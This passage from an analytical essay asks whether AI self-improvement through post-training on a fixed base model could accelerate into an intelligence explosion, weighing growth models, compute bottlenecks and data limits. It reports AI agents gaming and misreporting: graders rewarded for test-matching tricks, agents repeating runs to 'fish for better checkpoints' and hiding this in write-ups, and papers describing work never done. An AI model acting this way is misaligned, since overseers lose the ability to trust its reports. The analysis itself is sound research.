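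Chan and colleagues note that agents can quickly test changes to AI systems and see which ones speed up their own progress, while progress in biology may depend on slower and more expensive real-world feedback. AI could therefore become extremely good at AI research while improving much more slowly elsewhere.

Forethought still expects two slowdowns, one of them from data quality. Developers now get better data largely by drawing on what people already know, for example by paying experts to record their work or by training models to rebuild existing software. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to produce better examples than any that exist. Forethought thinks this is possible, because people can already write and check problems they couldn't solve, but it will take more thought and computing power.

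The other slowdown is what Forethought calls the paradigm tax. Models learned about the Transformer, the architecture they are built on, from a huge number of tutorials, discussions and programs that people wrote. A technique that AI has just invented has no such literature. Models need far more examples than people do to learn something new, so AI would have to generate a large and varied body of material on each important invention.

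Forethought argues that neither slowdown would stop progress from accelerating, because each would affect every step about equally. Suppose AI would take 4 months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman with no shortage of data, and 1 month to go from there to superintelligence. If every step takes 50 percent longer, these become 6 months and 1.5 months, and the second step is still four times as fast as the first.

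This works only if the handicap stays about the same. If the first step took 1.5 times as long as it would have with plentiful data and the second took 6 times as long, both would last six months and progress wouldn't accelerate. The handicap could grow if better models need tasks that take longer to check. A program can check a multiplication in a fraction of a second, but finding out whether a model has become better at choosing research projects may require waiting for the projects to finish. Forethought argues that the handicap might shrink instead. If data has already been getting harder to improve as it approaches expert level, past progress reflects some of that difficulty, and the difficulty might ease once AI is beyond that level. Overall, Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

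The argument is also about what happens after AI matches human researchers. Forethought accepts that the need for data could significantly delay that point, because what models learn from RL still seems to transfer only to a limited extent, and little data demonstrates good research judgement. A company might have to build environments for most parts of AI research, one after another.

### What a fixed base model takes away

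Some of Forethought's optimism depends on changes that a loop limited to post-training couldn't make. Forethought expects AI to master other kinds of work by inventing a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. It points out that learning methods transfer much better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm learned both games.

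Forethought lists four ways to get such a method: better algorithms for training from scratch, better learning from material in the model's context, better synthetic data, and new paradigms. A loop that never repeats pretraining can't use better algorithms for training from scratch, and probably can't use new paradigms. Forethought thinks better learning from context may require architectural changes as large as the introduction of the Transformer. That leaves the loop mainly with synthetic data, plus whatever improvement in context learning fine-tuning can bring.

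The paradigm tax could be lower or higher for a loop limited to post-training. Because the loop keeps its architecture, it should produce fewer inventions that are completely unfamiliar to its model. But it also has to teach the model about every new technique through post-training, since no later pretraining run will include the accumulated writing.

### The case that ability comes from practice

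Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, disputes that automating AI research would quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Reed expects that AI improving itself in a data centre would keep getting better at its tests without becoming much better at most things outside the data centre.

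Reed starts from the claim that models become good at what they practise. For most jobs, no record of practice exists. The internet has plenty of advice on running a company or negotiating a treaty, but very little that shows each decision and its result. Code is unusual because the text is the product. Learning from fewer examples doesn't help if there are no examples. Reed doubts that simulation can supply them, because a simulated market would have to include the preferences of customers and competitors, and some of that information appears only when real people make choices.

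Reed and Forethought both think AI could get far ahead in AI research while lacking data about other work, but they disagree about how hard it would be for AI to catch up in that other work. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from, although companies might refuse to share it. Forethought suggests checking that a new learning method works widely by developing it on some digital tasks and testing it on very different ones, such as accounting software or World of Warcraft. Reed doubts that researchers in a data centre would have a varied enough set of problems to tell a good method from a bad one. Forethought's test should at least expose a method that works only on code, but neither side has an experiment showing how well results on digital tasks predict results in, say, a factory.

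A software intelligence explosion doesn't require AI to be good at running a factory. Reed's argument counts against such an explosion only if AI research, like running a factory, depends on abilities that are hard to practise and score.

### Does training on mathematics and code transfer?

The shortage of other tasks wouldn't matter much if RL on mathematics and code made models better at everything, but the evidence for this is mixed and rather thin. The founder of an environment startup told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities. This fits the mixed results that Cheng and colleagues found on other tasks after RL on mathematics. Yuan and colleagues found transfer from string functions to number puzzles only in a model that had already learned the basics of the puzzles.

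Reed also argues that if RL generalised well, companies wouldn't need to buy environments that each fix a single weakness. According to Reed, Mechanize says one engineer spends about a week building an environment to correct one weakness in a frontier model. But training directly on a task could be worth paying for even when RL generalises well, and Mechanize has an interest in emphasising how much models need the environments it sells.

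In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) propose that AI abilities are so uneven because training rewards visible behaviour, and some mental functions that shape behaviour are hard to infer from it. Their examples include metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking) and cognitive flexibility. They find that existing benchmarks mostly measure what AI already does well, so a loop that built its rewards from those benchmarks would give little reward for improving other abilities.

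### Results on open-ended research

Most tests of AI research give the agent a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One was about how to describe and control the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from what a model for tables was trained to handle. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls and a separate GPU budget to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors then graded the results on a six-point scale.

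Both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1. The agents did all the engineering, including repairing broken GPU environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses were similar to the original authors', but the agents abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments and settled for negative results. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

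Each agent could send drafts to a copy of itself that saw only the paper and a review form. This reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats rather than changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a model may be better at judging research than at doing it, in which case its judgements could serve as a reward for RL.

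That would be a big step towards supplying the loop with rewards for research, but the experiment can't establish it. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The AI reviews also listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and one of the outside review tools recommended accepting early drafts. A useful test would check whether the reviewer can rank a mix of good and bad papers, and whether it still can after a model has trained with its reviews as the reward.

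Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders had their own favoured answers and knew that AI had written the papers. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness had similar problems, so the harness alone is unlikely to explain them. The results also fit those from other sciences. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), nine agents wrote 135 follow-up papers on problems from US national laboratories. None of the papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, usually because they described work that the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's records. A grader that read only the finished papers could reward such papers.

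Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Their evidence is largely the same NeurIPS experiment, which all three worked on, and a single experiment can't show that the gap is growing. In METR's tests, too, models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America. The gap therefore seems real, but METR's results don't show whether it is growing or shrinking either.

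Models complete much shorter tasks in AI companies' internal work than benchmarks suggest, and missing rewards probably don't explain all of the shortfall. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of task that models can complete 80 percent of the time. Benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents failed 75 percent of complex tasks on inference code, the software that runs trained models, even though that code should be easier to test than a research idea.

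How much this limits a self-improvement loop depends on how much of AI progress comes from open-ended research, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. A developer might make a lot of progress by improving well-chosen scores.

### What happens when the checker is wrong

A flawed grader can be worse than none. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a coding task it can't solve. Seven fail, and one passes by returning the exact values the tests check for. A correct grader would fail all eight, and the model would learn nothing from the task. With the flawed grader, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the cheating attempt scores about +2.6. In the earlier multiplication example, each right answer scored only +1.7 because right answers were more common. GRPO therefore reinforces a trick more strongly when it is rare, and on the hardest tasks the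 trick may be the only thing it can reinforce.

The measured success rate then becomes a poor guide to ability. If the model really solves a share p of tasks, and a share f of its wrong attempts pass anyway, the measured rate is

p + (1 − p)f.

If p stays at 30 percent while more training raises f from 5 to 50 percent, the measured rate rises from 33.5 to 65 percent, even though the model is no more capable.

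Rewards can tolerate some error. Reed cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written fixes that the benchmark SWE-bench accepts. If that share stayed constant, a higher score would still mean more acceptable fixes. The score stops being useful when training mainly increases the share of fixes that pass but shouldn't.

*InnovationEval*, a test by Epoch AI, found apparent progress of this kind in post-training research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong baseline. Their work was compared with a method that has a model teach itself from its own mistakes, taken from a recent paper neither agent had seen. When the agents struggled to improve, both repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky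 ones. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol left its repeats out entirely.

Picking the best of many runs can make luck look like progress. If the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above average, and the best of 100 about 2.5 points above. After Epoch's researchers excluded the gains from repeated runs and compared methods at similar training times, Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, and Fable 5's achieved none.

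A loop can guard against luck by testing again. Scoring the same checkpoint on fresh questions shows whether it got lucky on the first test. Repeating the whole method several times shows whether the training run was lucky, but multiplies the compute each experiment needs. Neither check helps if the grader consistently rewards the wrong thing, because a model that exploits the grader will pass again. Catching that requires an independent measure of the intended improvement, such as whether the new model's recipes produce better models when someone else trains and tests them.

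ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, estimates how much this might delay progress. The model separates two kinds of research judgement: knowing which small experiments will work at large scale, and knowing which measured gains reflect real value. AI can practise the first because the large run eventually gives an answer, while the second has no such check. If both improve equally fast, the model predicts AI that outperforms top experts in June 2027. If the second improves at a sixth of the speed, the date moves to February 2029. The slower rate is an assumption, not a measurement, and the forecast also includes rapid growth in computing power. A loop with fixed hardware wouldn't have that growth to compensate for poor judgement about what to measure.

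## Would leaving out pretraining make the loop fast enough to accelerate?

Leaving out pretraining could shorten one turn of the loop from months to weeks, or perhaps days, but shorter turns alone don't make progress accelerate. Progress accelerates only if each improvement speeds up later research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one. The standard model of a software intelligence explosion expresses that balance as a single number, r, the returns to research effort. The available estimates of r are rough and cover AI software in general, without isolating post-training.

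### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones proposed the underlying model in 1995 to describe how researchers produce new ideas. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out how recent work applies it to AI. Let A be software efficiency, the amount of AI work a developer gets from each unit of computing power, and let L be the amount of research labour. Software efficiency then improves at the rate

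dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β),

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ determines how much extra researchers help. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ = 0.5, they make it only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β = 0, a constant number of researchers improves A by the same percentage every year. If β = 1, they add the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total.

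Now suppose AI does all the research, and the developer has an amount of computing power C for running it. The labour supply is

L = CA,

since software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Substituting this into the first equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

With C fixed, δC^λ is just a constant, k, so

dA/dt = kA^r, where r = 1 + λ − β.

Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of kA^(r−1). If r is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, and progress accelerates. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, growth continues at a falling percentage rate. With r = 0.5, for example, A eventually grows with the square of time.

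Chan and colleagues define r as λ/β instead. The two definitions usually give different numbers, but r is above 1 under both exactly when λ is greater than β, meaning the extra labour outweighs the extra difficulty.

### What the estimates of r cover

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three areas of AI research and got central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 by either definition. Each doubling of A then takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues calculate that, starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. If the doublings kept shortening at that rate forever, A would become infinite after about 19 months, so the model must break down before then.

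The estimates are very uncertain. Two of the three 90 percent credible intervals extend below 1, and the widest goes from about 0.4 to 2.7. The average λ is also suspicious, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, while Ord takes λ to be at most 1. The ratio of λ to β may be roughly right even if neither number is.

Computing power also grew quickly over the period the data cover, so some of the progress attributed to research in the estimates may have depended on that growth. Chan and colleagues expect this to bias r upwards. Researchers are also hard to count, because a count limited to one field leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas that field borrows. In the equation L = CA, A should measure how efficiently models use compute when they run, but the estimates measure how efficiently they use it in training.

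The biggest problem with applying these estimates to a loop limited to post-training is that they describe whole fields, whose researchers could also change the architecture, the pretraining data and the size of the model. Chan and colleagues note that most estimates leave out post-training gains, which could make the true r for all software higher, but that doesn't mean r is high for post-training alone. If ideas for improving one fixed model run out sooner than ideas for improving AI in general, β is larger and r is smaller. Khatri and colleagues' experiments provide slight evidence that they do run out sooner, since several of the improvements they tested fixed the same instability and added little once the recipe was sound.

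### How a fixed base model limits the workforce

The equation assumes that better software keeps increasing the number of AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers a developer could run by dividing the tokens it can generate in a day by the tokens one researcher-day of work requires. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On one benchmark of AI research, models used an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. That gives the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a human expert needs no more computing power to run than today's models.

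The size and architecture of the base model largely determine how much computing power each token takes. A developer free to pretrain again could build a smaller or more efficient model and run more copies of it. With a fixed base model, post-training can save computing power mainly by reducing the number of tokens per task. If the model learned to do the same work in 250,000 tokens, the workforce would double to 40 million. Token use can't be halved many times, because the model still has to read files, write code and check results. Better serving software can produce more tokens from the same hardware, but it isn't post-training.

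Most of the growth in research labour would therefore have to come from better AI researchers rather than more of them. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how many additional researchers a gain in ability is worth. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. On their reading of earlier studies, one extra ECI point is worth about 16 to 35 percent more AI researchers, so ten points would be worth between 4.5 and 20 times as many. They warn that the underlying estimates are out of date and combine two studies with different tasks. The conversion could also be too low, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius, as Chan and colleagues point out.

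Ord notes that a model in which A stands for efficiency describes an explosion in labour, not in intelligence. Keeping the base model fixed mostly rules out an explosion in labour but leaves open one in intelligence. The equation is therefore useful for seeing what acceleration requires, but not for forecasting progress from post-training.

### When AI improves only one stage

Cunningham and colleagues analyse what happens when AI speeds up one part of AI development and not another. They expect larger gains where results are easy to check, such as in getting more out of an existing model, and smaller gains in designing architectures. Post-training should therefore be among the first stages to speed up.

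The result may be only what they call a growth spurt. In their example, a model needs two processes whose compute costs add up, so overall efficiency A depends on the efficiency of each process:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

Suppose pretraining and post-training each use half the compute a new model needs. If post-training becomes ten times more efficient, total efficiency improves 1.8-fold. If it becomes a thousand times more efficient, total efficiency still doesn't quite double, because pretraining uses as much compute as before.

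In a loop with one fixed base model, pretraining is already done, so this arithmetic doesn't apply to the resources the loop uses. But a similar limit may apply to the model's abilities. If good research depends on both what the model learned in pretraining and how well it uses that knowledge, improving only the second will bring smaller and smaller gains.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how close AI development as a whole is to accelerating without growth in its other inputs. In their calibration, it accelerates if a one-point rise in ECI makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Reported speed-ups among AI engineers since coding agents appeared suggest a figure of about 9 percent, though it has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

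The 15 percent threshold depends partly on how much ability has risen with training compute in the past, so it doesn't apply to a fixed base model. If the same proportional gain in efficiency raised the model's ability by only half as much, the threshold would double to about 30 percent.

### Generation time

The growth equation treats progress as continuous, as if a better AI researcher existed the moment anyone thought of an improvement. In practice, a developer has to find the improvement, train a new model and test it before it can contribute. Ord calls this delay the generation time and argues that it matters more than it does in most earlier models of AI progress.

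Suppose the turns of a loop take eight weeks, then four, two, one and so on, each half as long as the one before. Infinitely many turns would fit into 16 weeks, so A would pass every level before week 16 even if each turn added only one point. Now suppose no turn can take less than a day. After six turns, the loop reaches that minimum and completes one turn a day from then on. If each turn improves A by the same percentage, growth is then exponential and no longer accelerates.

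Ord generalises this into a theorem. Write T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on for the lengths of successive turns, and ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on for the gains. A grows without bound in a finite time if and only if

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite number, and
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows beyond every finite number.

Exceeding one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. If turns last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length has no limit, so A never becomes infinite in a finite time, even if every turn multiplies it by an enormous and growing factor. If the turns shorten slightly faster, so that their total length is finite, even gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are enough to make A infinite in that time.

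A post-training loop probably fails the first condition, since a training run has to take some time, and a limit set by the base model would make it fail the second. But nobody expects AI to become infinitely capable, and growth can accelerate dramatically without meeting either condition. For example, if every turn takes two weeks and adds A² to A, then A grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 in eight weeks. Ord adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up would be dangerous, because it would fit a decade of progress into each year.

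### What shorter turns would gain

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the question of whether a loop amplifies its own gains from the question of how fast it does so. The first depends on a number like the reproduction number of a disease:

R = χa/σ.

Here, a is how strongly a gain in research ability raises later research productivity, χ is the share of that effect that survives testing and reaches the next model, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one cycle to the next if R is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

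The length of the cycle, τ, doesn't appear in the formula, so a loop that fades with three-month cycles would also fade with two-week cycles, only sooner. But when R is above 1, these extra gains can't grow faster than ln(R)/τ, no matter how much research the developer does. If R is 1.5, they take at least 1.7 cycles to double, which is about five months with three-month cycles and 24 days with two-week cycles.

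This is the best argument for leaving out pretraining, but it assumes that R stays the same. Without pretraining, the loop can make fewer kinds of improvement, which could reduce a or raise σ. The gain per turn could also shrink. Four three-month turns that each double A would raise it 16-fold in a year. A loop with two-week turns would need to improve A by about 11 percent per turn to match that. At 5 percent per turn, A would rise only about 3.6-fold.

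Two weeks is only a guess at the generation time. Many post-training experiments take hours, but each turn of the loop includes a series of experiments, a full run of the chosen recipe and the final tests. Full runs could also get longer as developers train models on longer tasks. If each attempt at a task takes an hour and RL needs 1,000 steps, one after another, the run takes about six weeks. Developers can shorten this by overlapping the steps, but the model then learns partly from attempts by slightly older versions of itself. Ord suggests requiring frontier developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for RL with verifiable rewards.

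### The compute objection

Faster turns won't help much if AI researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Zhou and colleagues' agents, for instance, spent only about 4 percent of their campaign on reasoning, so even instant reasoning would barely have shortened it unless better ideas had reduced the number of jobs.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the economists' version of this objection. It uses a standard formula for combining two inputs, here compute C and research labour L. If both equal 1 today and count equally, the pace of software progress is

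(½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The number ρ says how well one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, they are poor substitutes, and a shortage of one limits progress no matter how much there is of the other. With compute fixed and ρ = −0.2, the formula gives:

| Research labour compared with today | Pace of progress compared with today |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.8 times |
| 1,000 times | 10 times |
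| 1 million times | 24 times |
| Unlimited | 32 times |

Even an unlimited supply of perfect researchers could therefore speed up progress only about 30-fold, and the pace would then fall as ideas became harder to find. The maximum is very sensitive to ρ. It is about 6-fold if ρ is −0.4 (a value based on US manufacturing), about 100-fold at −0.15, and about 1,000-fold at −0.1, and there is no maximum if ρ is zero.

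Forethought thinks ρ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. The economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also describe what happens when a factory adds workers, not when its workers become smarter. Forethought also argues that developers need only one good way around the bottleneck, such as running smaller experiments, stopping bad ones early or improving harnesses.

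These points give more reason to doubt the economic estimates than to accept any particular value of ρ. Forethought put the chance of a software explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 percent. It defined such an explosion as gains in under a year equivalent to at least 100,000 times more training compute, and it did not limit those gains to post-training.

### Two opposite results from the same data

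In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how well labour and compute replace each other inside AI companies, using data on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is unrelated to Burtsev's σ. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising company uses σ percent more compute per worker. A σ above 1 means labour and compute are good substitutes, and a σ below 1 corresponds to a negative ρ in Forethought's formula.

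Their first estimate was 2.58, which would mean abundant AI labour could make up for scarce compute. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had responded by using far more of it per worker.

The second estimate measured the supply of experiments instead of raw compute. Whitfill and Wu reasoned that useful experiments have to grow with frontier models, so they divided research compute by the compute used to train models. They estimated σ at −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more labour without more large experiments adds nothing, and software progress would accelerate only if it could have accelerated with a constant number of human researchers, which they find fairly implausible.

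With only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, the data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute. A different constant share would give the same estimates of σ, but if the true share changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong, because the assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant.

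Compute could prevent an explosion even if it isn't a hard limit. In the intermediate case, where σ is 1, each input contributes according to its share of costs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If only labour can grow, λ/β therefore has to exceed 3, instead of 1, for progress to accelerate. All of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are well below 3. This adjustment matters most if those estimates reflect labour and compute growing together, the bias Chan and colleagues warn about.

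### Do cheap post-training experiments escape the bottleneck?

Keeping the base model fixed removes one reason for experiments to need more compute over time. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, better algorithms don't increase the number of frontier experiments, because the frontier run grows along with everything else. With one base model, the target can stay the same size, so a technique that halves the compute needed for a full post-training run doubles the number of full-sized experiments a developer can run. But developers may make the runs larger instead. Cursor, for instance, increased its RL compute 20-fold between two models with the same base.

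Suppose a full post-training run takes two weeks and uses a tenth of a developer's research compute. The developer can then do ten runs at once, or 260 a year, which is too few to keep millions of AI researchers busy. It could instead run 260,000 experiments a year at a thousandth of the size, but these would help only if their results held at full size.

Results from small pretraining experiments often don't carry over to large models, because some innovations help mainly at larger scales, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that found pretraining algorithms improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. An agent that tested only on small models could discard some of the best ideas. But researchers can already predict a good deal about large pretraining runs from much smaller ones, and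 Chan and colleagues think AI could improve these predictions.

In post-training, an agent can do short runs on the actual base model without changing its size, but it is hard to predict the results of a long run from a short one. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, an agent that stopped runs early would have rejected the longer answers that eventually did better. The curve that predicted the end of their longest run was fitted to the whole first half of that run. Short runs can probably find bugs and compare training speeds, but finding recipes with a higher limit may still take long runs.

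AI researchers also compete with their own experiments for chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as reporting that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models grew 100-fold in six months. With fixed hardware, a developer that runs more AI researchers has to take compute from other uses, likely including experiments.

### AIDE², a loop without any training

Some of these questions are easier to study in a loop that never trains its model, such as AIDE², the harness-rewriting system in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*.

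In AIDE², an outer agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 proposes a change to a research agent's code. The changed agent, running on Gemini 3 Flash, then works on machine learning, algorithm design and harness engineering tasks with a fixed budget. AIDE² keeps the change only if the agent's overall grade on hidden data is the best so far.

In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 changes and accepted seven, which raised the agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco AI, the company behind AIDE², had spent two years developing a research agent that scored 0.749. Part of the gain may be luck, since AIDE² kept the best of many noisy scores. But the final agent also matched or beat the company's agent on four benchmarks that played no part in the selection, including one on weather forecasting.

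The final agent searched more widely and used its budget better. The original always built on its highest-scoring solution, while the final one kept several strategies going and regularly tried a different strategy on the best solution. It also replaced the full history of past attempts in its prompts with a short summary, which made typical prompts 7 to 50 times shorter and left money for more attempts.

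Ord gives seconds as the time scale for designing a better harness, but AIDE² took about two hours per proposed change because it had to run each new agent on the tasks. The accepted changes came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, with no sign of acceleration. The same outer agent proposed every change, so there was no particular reason to expect the pace to increase.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* reports a separate experiment, the ignition test, on whether an improved agent is also better at improving agents. All six runs started from the fifth accepted version. That version also served as the outer agent in three runs, and the company's own agent did in the other three. After 50 steps, the average grades were 0.780 with the improved agent in charge and 0.782 with the company's agent. Runs led by the improved agent got close to their final grade after about 20 steps,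 compared with 40 for the others, but the runs varied so much that the team calls the result inconclusive.

Ord expects a loop that redesigns only its harness, with the model inside fixed, to run out of improvements quickly. The similar final grades fit that expectation, but they could also reflect the limits of the tasks. Post-training changes the model itself, so it may have more room to improve. Testing it the same way would also take more compute, because the old and new models would each have to run several complete post-training campaigns, and three runs on each side were already too few for AIDE².

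## What would happen as the loop neared the base model's limit?

The growth equation dA/dt = kA^r has no upper limit, and with r above 1 it sends software efficiency, A, to infinity. A real process would stop earlier. Ord notes that explosive growth could bend into an S-curve near some upper bound, and shows how to add a bound, K, to ordinary exponential growth. The same change to the accelerating version, with k set to 1, gives

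dA/dt = A^r(1 − A/K).

While A is much smaller than K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth looks unlimited. As A approaches K, the bracket falls to zero and growth stops.

### A worked example

Suppose A starts at 1 and r is 1.5. These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody has measured K for any base model, or r for post-training alone. Dividing the equation by A gives the proportional growth rate,

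√A × (1 − A/K).

The first factor rises with A because better software does better research, and the second falls because less remains to be found. The derivative of their product is 1/(2√A) − 3√A/(2K), which is zero at A = K/3, so growth is fastest when A is a third of the way to the ceiling.

| Ceiling K | Growth is fastest at A = | Fastest growth compared with the start | Time to reach 90% of K |
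|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | the same | 2.1 years |
| 30 | 10 | 2.2 times | 2.2 years |
| 1,000 | 333 | 12 times | 2.0 years |

The times assume that, without a ceiling, A would start out growing at 100 percent a year.

With K = 3, the loop slows from the start, even though r is well above 1. With K = 1,000, it accelerates a great deal. But all three loops take about two years to get most of the way to their ceilings, because a loop with more room to improve also improves faster. How long a loop keeps improving is therefore a poor guide to how high its ceiling is.

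Early progress isn't much help in estimating K either. A takes 0.90 years to triple if K is 30 and 0.85 years if K is 1,000, a difference of less than three weeks. Noise in any real measurement would probably hide that difference.

The result also depends heavily on r. If r is 1.2, growth peaks at K/6, where it is only 2.3 times as fast as at the start, even with K = 1,000.

### How the ceiling takes hold

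In this equation, the ceiling has little effect until A is fairly close to it. Forethought's model of software limits instead lowers r by the same amount each time software efficiency doubles, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. The ceiling therefore holds back progress from the first doubling.

Suppose r again starts at 1.5 and the ceiling is ten doublings away, at about 1,000 times the starting level. Under Forethought's rule, r falls by 0.15 with each doubling, so it is below 1 after the fourth. With the other settings matched to the example above, the fifth doubling is the fastest, at only about 2.3 times the speed of the first. In the simpler equation, the fastest doubling is about ten times as fast as the first. So with the same ceiling and starting r, one model can predict explosive progress while another predicts only a temporary speed-up.

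Forethought says its rule could be too aggressive or too conservative. There is some reason to expect post-training progress to slow gradually, since several of the improvements that Khatri and colleagues tested fixed the same problem. If improvements overlap like that, each one reduces the gain from the others, long before the model reaches its limit.

Forethought also had to guess the ceiling. It assumed that software as a whole could become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient after AI takes over research, and described this guess as a massive remaining uncertainty. The range includes gains from new architectures and new pretraining runs, so it can't be used as an estimate of K.

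### Ways out of post-training

A developer could stop before reaching K. K is the limit for only one base model, so once progress from post-training slows, the agents may be better used to improve or replace that model.

The smallest step is more mid-training, which continues next-token training on the existing network. For the largest K2 model, mid-training used about an eighth as many tokens as pretraining. If pretraining takes three months, that much mid-training would take about 11 days. This would nearly double a two-week turn of the loop, but the turn would still be much shorter than a full retraining. In Cursor's experiments, models with more mid-training on code earned higher rewards after RL, which suggests that mid-training raises K. However, it can't make the network larger or change its architecture.

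A developer could also pretrain a new model on data the loop has produced. Every RL run produces many solutions that passed a check, including some to problems the base model rarely solved. A new base model trained on them might solve such problems often enough for RL to move on to harder ones. This kind of training can also take much less compute. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate the language model BERT, which kept 97 percent of BERT's abilities with 3 percent of the compute. But imitation mostly carries over what the loop has already achieved, so the new model would have to get further by other means.

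The third way past the limit is to have the improved agents do pretraining research. Even a loop that stopped at K = 3 would leave the developer with the equivalent of three times as many AI researchers, who could look for better architectures and pretraining data. The gain might be smaller than that, because agents that have become good at post-training may not be as good at pretraining, where experiments take longer and small ones can give misleading results.

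### What retraining costs in time

Training a new base model brings back the delay that the loop was meant to avoid. With fixed hardware, a developer can shorten a pretraining run only by using less compute, and has to make up the difference with better software.

Suppose the first run takes three months and each later run takes half as long as the last. Any number of runs would then fit into six months. But each run would also use half as much compute as the last, so researchers would have to double training efficiency between runs just to produce an equally good model. If they quadrupled it, one doubling would make up for the shorter run and the other would improve the model. If they kept every run at three months, the whole gain would go into improving the model, but they would get only four new base models a year.

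Forethought tested a variant of its software explosion scenario in which researchers retrain models from scratch and use part of their progress to make training runs faster. It still concluded that, averaged over a year, AI progress could easily be more than 3 times as fast as in recent years and might be more than 10 times as fast, but not 30 times without a major change of paradigm. If that is right, retraining slows a broad software explosion without preventing it, and the time saved by staying within post-training matters less than it first appears. The variant still depends on Forethought's guesses about r and the distance to the limits of software.

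A developer can keep running the loop while a new base model trains. In three months, a loop with two-week turns could complete about six more turns. Its recipes, tasks and graders would mostly carry over to the new model, but its trained parameters would not, so the developer would have to run post-training again from the start. The loop and the base model's training would also compete for the same chips.

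### Why a new base model may need more compute

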